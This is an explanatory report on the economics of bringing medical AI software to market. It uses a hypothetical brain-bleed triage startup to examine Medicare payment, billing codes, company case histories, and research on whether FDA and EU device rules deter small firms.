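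Suppose the startup charges $60,000 a year, and a hospital performs 10,000 head CTs a year, of which 500 show a bleed. The software costs the hospital $120 per bleed. If an extra day in a hospital bed costs $3,000, the hospital recovers its money by saving 20 bed-days a year, or one for every 25 patients with a bleed. The startup would have to show that earlier reading shortens stays, which its accuracy study does not measure.

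At that price, the startup needs 60 hospitals to cover spending of $300,000 a month. If it signs four a month, it reaches that number in 15 months and loses about $2.1 million on the way, on top of the $6.3 million it spent before the first sale. A founder who raises only enough money to reach clearance will run out before revenue covers spending.

### Billing codes

A billing code lets a hospital or doctor charge an insurer each time they use the software, but it doesn't guarantee payment. The American Medical Association creates and maintains these codes, known as CPT codes, which identify services on claims. The insurer then decides whether to cover the service and, separately, how much to pay. Medicare can cover only what is "reasonable and necessary".

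HeartFlow's software uses a CT scan to estimate how much each narrowing in the heart's arteries restricts blood flow. The FDA granted its De Novo request in November 2014. Temporary billing codes took effect in January 2018, and Medicare began paying hospitals about $1,450 per outpatient test. Medicare cut the payment to about $950 in 2020. A permanent code took effect in January 2024, more than nine years after the FDA granted the request.

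A single CMS decision can change a product's prospects. Hall (2026), in *CMS Reverses Decision and Issues New Outpatient CPT Code for Ultrasound-Based QTscan*, reports that from January 1, 2027 hospitals can bill Medicare for outpatient diagnostic breast exams with the QTscan, an ultrasound device that is not AI software. According to Vaidya (2026), in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*, CMS had planned to stop paying for remote patient monitoring by third parties but delayed this until 2029 after the industry protested. Companies that earn fees from this monitoring now have two more years of revenue, which may end in 2029.

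Medicare has struggled to price software because it built its outpatient rates around staff time, equipment and supplies, and a trained model uses almost none of these. If a hospital pays a flat subscription, the cost per patient depends on how many patients it scans, and if it pays per use, CMS worries that the fee could encourage unnecessary use.

In July 2026 CMS proposed an interim policy for 2027 on paying for AI diagnostic software. Becker's calls it the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure for these products, in *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. The category, newly named "Software as a Medical Service", would contain 36 codes, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026). These include codes for automated analysis of retinal images and for the kind of blood-flow estimate that HeartFlow sells.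 CMS would move 21 codes that it already pays separately into "new technology" payment groups at roughly their 2026 rates. Some other codes would stay conditionally packaged, meaning that Medicare often includes their cost in the payment for another service.

CMS also asked whether it should discount software used alongside another procedure. Medicare's usual discount is half, so a test paid at $950 would bring in $475 if the hospital billed it with something more expensive. The discount could matter more than the base rate to a company whose software always accompanies a scan or an operation. In a related proposal, CMS would move algorithm-only tests from the laboratory fee schedule to the physician fee schedule, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways*.

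CMS finalized the 2027 outpatient rule on November 3, 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*). The 2026 rates apply until December 31, and a company should take its 2027 rate from the final rule, not the July proposal.

The examples in Discoveries in Health Policy are all analyses that produce a new result, such as a risk score or a measurement. None is a triage alert, which produces no such result. If the startup wants its own code, it could later build a product that measures the volume of a bleed, which might qualify.

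### Medicare's add-on payment for new technology

Medicare normally pays hospitals a single sum per inpatient case, but under its new technology add-on payment, they can temporarily receive extra money for using an approved new product. Viz.ai's stroke alert, ContaCT, was the first AI software to qualify. From October 1, 2020, Medicare paid hospitals up to $1,040 per case for using it.

Hospitals often receive less than the maximum. The add-on is 65% of the technology's cost or 65% of the case's total cost above Medicare's standard payment, whichever is less. The $1,040 maximum is 65% of a $1,600 cost per patient. If a stroke case cost the hospital $4,000 more than the standard payment, the hospital received the full $1,040. If it cost $500 more, the hospital received $325, and if it cost no more than the standard payment, the hospital received nothing. The payment went to the hospital, so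 Viz.ai benefited only if the prospect of receiving it persuaded hospitals to subscribe.

To qualify under the standard criteria, a product must be new, be costly compared with the usual payment, and substantially improve care. The brain-bleed startup would probably fail on newness, because Medicare treats a product as old if it works similarly to an existing one, for the same kind of patient and in the same payment group. The startup argues in its 510(k) that its software closely resembles CuraRad-ICH, and Medicare could refuse the add-on because of that resemblance. Viz.ai did not have this problem, because ContaCT had no predicate.

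Medicare also requires FDA authorization by May 1 for add-on payments that start that October. A product cleared on June 30, 2028 would miss the deadline and could not receive add-on payments until October 2029, 15 months after clearance.

Until now, a Breakthrough designation has made the add-on easier to get, because designated devices did not have to show substantial clinical improvement. CMS approved 19 new add-ons for the year that began on October 1, 2026, 16 of them through this easier route (Franco and Hananoki, 2026, *CMS Releases Fiscal Year 2027 IPPS and LTCH Final Rule*). CMS is closing that route to applications for fiscal 2028 onward, apart from a limited transition. Companies that sought the designation partly for the add-on will need better clinical evidence than they had planned for.

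Medicare's add-on payment for new technology generally lasts two to three years. Thirteen technologies lost theirs for fiscal 2027 because Medicare no longer considers them new. A company can use the add-on to win its first customers, but at renewal the hospital has to decide whether the software is worth buying with its own money.

### Payment tied to outcomes

The brain-bleed startup can't join Medicare's ACCESS model, which ties payment for chronic care to patients' results, but it could write similar terms into its own contracts. A hospital might pay $40,000 a year, plus $20,000 if the median wait for flagged outpatient scans falls below an hour. Both sides would need to agree on a baseline, because waits could also fall if the hospital hired another radiologist. The startup wouldn't fully control whether it earned the bonus, because radiologists would have to act on the alerts.

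### Bills in Congress

Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced the Health Tech Investment Act in April 2025. It would keep algorithm-based services in Medicare's new technology payment groups for at least five years, which would protect companies from early cuts like HeartFlow's. The Ensuring Patient Access to Critical Breakthrough Products Act, introduced in the House the same year, would give Breakthrough devices about four years of temporary Medicare coverage. Either bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced if it has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so a startup should not count on either in its budget.

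### Pear, Woebot and HeartFlow

Pear Therapeutics sold apps that doctors prescribed for addiction and insomnia. They were not AI products, but Pear faced the same payment problem. The FDA granted a De Novo request for its first app, reSET, in September 2017. In the trial supporting that decision, 40.3% of patients who used reSET alongside treatment stayed abstinent, compared with 17.6% of those who received only the usual treatment. Pear went public in December 2021 at a valuation of about $1.6 billion. In 2022 doctors wrote more than 45,000 prescriptions for its apps, but its revenue was only $12.7 million, or about $280 per prescription.

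On April 7, 2023, Pear filed for bankruptcy in Delaware and cut about 170 jobs, 92% of its staff. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers, saying they could deny payment for necessary and effective treatments. Buyers paid about $6 million for the company's products and patents in a court-supervised sale. In January 2025, almost two years after the bankruptcy, Medicare began paying clinicians who supply certain mental health apps. It defined the eligible apps by the device type that Pear's reSET had created.

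Woebot Health began with an unregulated app, launched in 2017, that offered exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy through a chatbot whose replies people had written in advance. About 1.5 million people used it. The company also wanted an authorized product, and in 2021 the FDA gave its program for postpartum depression a Breakthrough designation. Woebot closed the app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that the agency had not worked out how to regulate large language models. By 2025 people could also talk to general chatbots for free, which must have made a scripted one harder to sell.

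HeartFlow took the slow route to a public listing. It added software that measures plaque in heart arteries, which the FDA cleared in 2022, and raised about $317 million when it listed on Nasdaq in August 2025. In 2024, a decade after its De Novo grant, it had $125.8 million in revenue but still lost $96.4 million, so even this success depended on investors willing to wait.

Three companies can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is or what caused it. Pear might have survived with lower spending, and HeartFlow might have failed with less capital. Many companies with similar plans closed without news coverage or sold for undisclosed sums. The cases do show that a product can be authorized and still not attract enough paying customers, as happened to Pear, and that a large audience like Woebot's doesn't guarantee enough money to pay for authorization.

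### Evidence for payers

The FDA, hospitals and insurers ask different questions about the same product.

| Who decides | Main question | Evidence for the brain-bleed software |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Is it as safe and effective as its predicate? | Sensitivity and specificity on 274 scans |
| Hospital | Will it save time or money here? | Waiting times and length of stay at similar hospitals |
| Medicare or a private insurer | Are patients better off than with usual care, and at what cost? | Treatment times, disability, deaths and spending, compared with patients treated without the software |

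Most companies have only the evidence they needed for FDA clearance. Of the 70 orthopedic AI devices that Lee, Jay and colleagues studied, 48 were tested on stored data, 16 had no clinical testing, and only six had a prospective trial. The median study included 208 patients. The FDA cleared all of these devices, but an insurer can learn little from this evidence about whether surgery went better.

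HeartFlow collected evidence early on how its product changes care. PLATFORM, a 2015 study that it funded, followed 584 patients with suspected heart disease. Among those whose doctors had planned an invasive test with a catheter in the heart's arteries, the HeartFlow strategy led doctors to cancel 61% of the procedures. An insurer can put a price on a canceled procedure much more easily than on a gain in sensitivity. The study compared successive groups of patients instead of assigning them at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

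Pear's experience shows that good evidence may not be enough to get insurers to pay. The company had a controlled trial showing a clear benefit, which few AI device companies can match, but in 2022 Medicare had no way to pay for an app. A founder should therefore find out whether a code or budget exists for the product before paying for a study meant to persuade insurers.

The brain-bleed startup can answer part of the hospital's question with the study it already plans. When it asks three hospitals for test scans, it can also ask when each scan arrived, when a radiologist opened it, when treatment began and how long the patient stayed. For the 137 patients with a bleed, it could then compare the actual wait with the time its software would have taken to send an alert. This adds a few lines to the data agreement, and a hospital may be unable to supply these times later. If the startup ran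 a separate six-month study after clearance, it would spend $1.8 million while customers waited for the results.

The comparison would show only how much time the software could save. Measuring the actual savings requires a hospital that uses the alerts, so the startup could offer its first customer a discount in return for records from before and after installation. It can also ask insurers what evidence they would want, since the FDA lets companies invite them to Pre-Submission meetings. If they ask for a larger trial than the startup can afford, it should drop them from the plan and sell to hospitals.

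The founders may also find that radiologists at the three hospitals already open most scans with a bleed within a few minutes. In that case, they will learn in September 2027 that they need customers with slower queues, when almost $4 million of their planned spending is still to come.

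## Whether FDA rules hold startups back

The brain-bleed startup expects to spend about $6.3 million before its first sale, and part of that is the cost of getting FDA clearance. Critics argue that such costs keep good companies and products off the market. Their argument has four premises:

1. Authorization costs a company roughly the same amount whether it is big or small.
2. A small company has less money and fewer sales to cover that cost.
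3. Fewer small companies therefore enter the market, and patients get fewer useful products.
4. The safety that patients gain doesn't make up for the products they lose.

### What clearance costs a small company

The startup pays the FDA only a small fee, but waiting for an average radiology review costs it about $1.5 million, nearly a quarter of what it spends before its first sale. The accuracy study and engineering records add to the cost, though hospitals would want some of the same evidence anyway.

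A company that already sells to 1,000 hospitals at $60,000 a year each takes in $1.5 million in about nine days. The startup would take five months to bring in the same amount from the 60 hospitals it needs to break even. A large company can also put its staff on other products during a review. The small-business discount saves the startup about two days of spending, so it barely narrows the gap.

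The first two premises therefore hold, at least in outline. They don't show that the cost is high enough to keep companies out.

### First entrants with high-risk devices

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first device of each type with the ones that followed. The sample covered 847 premarket approvals from 1977 to 2007, in 249 product codes, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). First entrants spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than followers, which implies about 28 months compared with 21. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, that early movers had a regulatory advantage.

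Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts the added cost at $6.7 million on top of an average of $94 million, which matches the average in the 2010 industry survey.

Private companies with revenues under $500 million also made a smaller share of the first devices (7%) than of the follow-on devices (14%). Stern considers this consistent with delay being more costly for firms that are short of money. But large firms may also make more of the first devices because they do more research, and the $500 million cutoff includes companies much larger than a typical startup. Stern has acknowledged that the data cover only devices that the FDA eventually approved, and that being first to market has commercial advantages.

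Few AI companies seek premarket approval. The closest equivalent for most pioneers is a De Novo request, which takes about twice as long as a 510(k). Small firms don't seem to avoid De Novo requests, since they make up a larger share of the companies filing them than of those filing 510(k)s. The FDA defines a small business differently than Stern does, and more than half of De Novo requests fail, so many of these companies may never sell their product. Still, the pattern Stern found for high-risk devices doesn't clearly hold for moderate-risk ones.

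### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether FDA rules keep companies out. Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied established device types that the FDA had moved to a lower risk class. The agency had moved 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. It had also moved dozens of simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, which exempted them from the 510(k).

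Rogers compared each type with similar types that stayed in their class, a method called difference-in-differences. The two groups had followed similar trends for the decade before the reclassification, so the reclassification is the likely cause of any later divergence. Rogers looked for changes in patents, FDA submissions, insurance claims and reports of injuries.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
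|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patents and FDA submissions up 140% to 315% | Patents up 62%, but not a statistically clear increase in the main comparison |
| New firms | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change, though hospitalizations may have risen | Hospitalizations down 61% to 71% |

The 600% increase started from a very low base, and a device type that used to attract one new firm a decade attracted about seven. After a move to Class II, submissions rose about 850% among the quarter of firms with the least FDA experience and about 50% among the quarter with the most. Patenting rose most among the firms with the fewest assets, but Rogers had asset figures only for publicly traded companies.

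These results support the idea that premarket rules keep small and inexperienced firms out. The entry and innovation findings have pointed in the same direction across several drafts, though the size of the estimates has changed. Rogers (2023) had estimated the increase in new firms at about tenfold after a move to Class II and 200% after a move to Class I.

The price findings are less stable. A Cato Institute brief on an early 2023 draft reported a 40% fall in procedure prices after a move from Class III to Class II. That result is no longer in the latest draft. The 32% fall after a move to Class I is based on only 15 device types that Rogers could match to medical procedures using a language model. When professional medical coders did the matching, the fall was about 13%.

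### How far this applies to AI software

Most AI software is already in Class II, so it cannot get the large gains that came from leaving Class III. Companies now want an exemption from the 510(k), as in Harrison.ai's petition. The exemption would resemble a move from Class II to Class I, which Rogers found had a weaker effect on innovation than a move out of Class III. The products that moved to Class I were also much simpler than software that reads scans.

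The safety findings are even harder to apply. Rogers attributes the fall in injuries mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, clearance gave many Class II manufacturers substantial protection against injury claims. Losing it when their products moved to Class I gave them more reason to make those products safe. In support of this explanation, safety improved most at large firms, which have more to lose in court, and did not improve after a 2015 deregulation of devices that already lacked this protection.

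If patients can already sue the maker of a triage product, an exemption would add no new legal pressure. A startup also has little to lose in court, because it can go bankrupt if a judgment exceeds its assets. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their products. Since a missed bleed often goes unnoticed, lawsuits and injury reports would understate the harm from bad software.

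Rogers also found that relaxing the rules early in a technology's life can raise risk, because companies are still discovering how the devices fail. On average, the estimated effect on safety became favorable when a technology was about 30 years old for a move from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years old for a move from Class II to Class I. The 63-year figure is imprecise, but triage software is far younger than that. The FDA created the category in 2018, and even CT scanners have been in hospitals only since the 1970s.

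Rogers estimated in 2023 that moving all of the roughly 2,500 Class II device types to Class I could be worth $132 billion a year. The later age threshold weakens this extrapolation because only a quarter of Class II types are old enough to meet it.

### What AI founders and company records show

Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage American AI startups, seven of them in health care, for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of those who discussed FDA rules found the process burdensome and inconsistent. One said it contributed to her company's decision to drop AI products she thought could save lives in favor of something more profitable. Others looked for gray areas in the rules, or tried to win customers' trust by publishing their results in journals instead. One thought the FDA was unfairly hard on startups because it already knew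 the big companies.

The founders disagreed about the evidence the FDA requires. One called the amount of data needed for clearance "relatively low" but said getting it still took a lot of money. Another, whose company had considered software to confirm that a test was normal, called the standard "statistically insanely hard" to meet.

These interviews show how rules can change a founder's plans, but not how often this happens. Winecoff and Watkins recruited more companies with FDA concerns once the subject came up, so the sample probably overstates how common those concerns are. The founders may also blame the FDA for decisions that had several causes. The interviews took place before Congress wrote change control plans into law and before the FDA loosened its policy on decision support.

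Startups compare more favorably in company records. Shermatov and colleagues linked FDA clearances to company accounts in a September 2026 study, defining a startup as a firm no more than five years old with fewer than ten employees. Among small firms, startups were more likely to bring out an AI device than others with similar size, patents and research partnerships. The difference was about 2.4 percentage points, which is large given that only about 5% of the study's yearly company records involved an AI device. Across firms of all sizes, there was no clear difference under one of the two statistical methods.

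Startups had much lower output per employee, probably because they hired people before they had many sales. Every company in the study had at least one cleared device, so the study can't measure how many startups gave up before clearance.

Shermatov and colleagues also suggest helping small firms by subsidizing their access to shared clinical data. In their study, an additional outside research partner raised a small firm's chance of introducing an AI device by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a large firm. A shared archive of labeled scans could save the brain-bleed startup months of negotiating with hospitals without lowering the standard its software has to meet.

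### Europe's stricter rules

The European Union, by contrast, tightened its rules. It adopted a new Medical Device Regulation in 2017, after scandals that included a manufacturer's use of non-medical silicone in implants. The regulation put much medical software in higher risk classes, where companies have to get a certificate from a "notified body", an organization that checks devices against the rules.

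For *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, Svempe (2026) emailed 691 contacts at companies with software on the EU's device database and received 35 replies. Thirty-one of these companies said the regulation's added costs had a significant or severe impact. Six of the 26 that had planned a new product canceled one, and eight of the 23 with more than one product withdrew one. Ten were considering closing. Twenty of the 29 that needed a notified body reported problems with one.

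About 5% of the companies surveyed replied, and those with complaints were probably more likely to do so. The survey had no comparison group, so some canceled products might have failed anyway. Even so, reports of canceled launches are better evidence than opinions about red tape, because they describe what companies did. All four large companies that replied reported at least a moderate impact from the added costs, so the burden did not fall only on small firms.

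*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that, until recently, the claim that Europe's delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own statements. It cites a 2026 economic model of one way delays could reduce innovation. A patent's term starts when the company files for it, so a longer review leaves fewer years of protected sales. The model estimates that three more years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13%. Lost patent years matter less to the brain-bleed startup, because its software will probably be out of date long before a patent on it expires.

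### What companies and patients gain from review

AI device authorizations have grown quickly, and more than half of the manufacturer groups on the FDA's list have only one entry. FDA rules don't stop small companies from entering the market. But authorizations could grow just as quickly even if the rules kept out half of the possible products, so this growth doesn't show how many more companies would have entered under looser rules.

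How much patients lose when a product never reaches the market depends on what else hospitals can buy. Many companies already have clearances for triage software, so patients would lose little if another company gave up on a similar product. They lose more when nobody makes a product at all, as may happen with software for children.

Clearance also helps a small company sell. One founder told Winecoff and Watkins that customers were "much more receptive to the FDA stamp than they are to stats". In Svempe's survey, between 21 and 24 of the 35 companies thought European certification was worthwhile when selling to medical professionals, institutions, governments or insurers, but only eight thought so when selling to individual consumers. Investors may value clearance too, as Abulibdeh and colleagues argue, though there is little direct evidence of how much.

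Clearance probably helps an unknown company more than a famous one, whose name already reassures buyers. It also lets a startup use one study for many customers. The startup's accuracy study needs 822 expert readings. If 60 hospitals had no regulator to rely on and each required its own study of that size, the startup would need 49,320 readings. Some hospitals still test software themselves, but they can do a smaller check if the FDA has already reviewed the main study.

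Clearance can reassure buyers only if bad products have trouble getting it. The FDA rarely refuses a radiology 510(k), but companies with weak evidence may withdraw, narrow their claims or never file. The FDA also puts most submissions on hold before clearing them.

The best economic case for testing before sale comes from *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020), which estimated how much testing of high-risk heart devices would give the greatest total benefit to society. The paper could not distinguish US policy from that ideal, and found that the European Union, whose rules were looser at the time, could gain from more testing. According to Rogers, more than 80% of the heart stents sold in the EU were not available in the United States. So a country can have far fewer products without being worse off overall, because doctors know more about the ones they have.

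Triage software probably needs less testing than a stent, because a stent is much riskier than an alert and a surgeon can't easily replace a bad stent. The software still needs some testing, because a hospital that bought software with low sensitivity might not notice the extra missed bleeds, just as it might not notice drift.

FDA review reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Few companies have shown that their software improves patients' health, and studies of recalls can't measure how many bad products the review has kept off the market. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. To establish it, critics would need to show how much harm AI software would do without review, and nobody has measured that.

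### Strict rules and unclear rules

A rule can cost a company money because it requires a lot or because the company can't tell what it requires. Lowering a strict standard may let worse products through, but regulators can clarify an unclear one without necessarily doing so.

Stern's findings suggest that much of the delay for first entrants came from unclear rules. Approval times had little to do with how new the technology was, but they fell when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* also distinguishes uncertainty about how a technology works from uncertainty about what an application must contain. According to Rogers' account of Stern's work, guidance cut approval times for newer firms by roughly 40%. Some of that drop may come from reviewers' experience, since the FDA tends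 to write guidance after they have seen several similar devices.

Companies elsewhere have similar complaints. In Svempe's survey, 19 of the 35 companies said they did not have enough regulatory guidance, and help with certification was the support they most wanted.

For the brain-bleed startup, a stricter standard and late notice of it add separate costs. The startup planned its study on 108 scans with a bleed, to show a sensitivity above 80%. If reviewers want 85% instead, the same formula gives about 362 scans, so the stricter standard adds the cost of finding another 254. If the startup learns this on day 60 of the review, it may have to collect those scans during a 180-day hold, at a cost of $1.8 million. A clear rule would save most of that $1.8 million without changing the standard.

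The founder who wanted to confirm normal tests faced a strict standard, and clearer guidance would not have helped much. If the brain-bleed startup wanted its software to clear scans as normal without a radiologist, and had to show that it missed fewer than 1 bleed in 100, it would need to test about 300 scans with a bleed and miss none of them. If the software also had to rule out nine other conditions to the same standard, the startup would need about 3,000 abnormal scans. The standard is still reasonable, because patients with a missed bleed might go home untreated.

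Unclear rules are hardest on newcomers. In an example based on Rogers's estimates of how companies learn the FDA's process, a company's first device takes two years to get through and its second takes one. In a simulation, making the process easier to learn raised submissions of new devices by up to 63%, and the least experienced firms gained most. The simulation used older kinds of devices, so the 63% figure may not hold for AI software. A startup can learn faster by hiring consultants or asking the FDA for feedback through a free Pre-Submission, though some inexperienced companies told researchers they struggled to use hired experts well.

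The rules are much clearer for some kinds of AI software than for others. The startup can read the special controls for triage software before it buys any scans, and it can study the published summaries of cleared competitors. No such regulation exists for its report-drafting assistant. The startup can ask the FDA which study to run, but the agency is still working out its policy on generative AI and may later want a different one.
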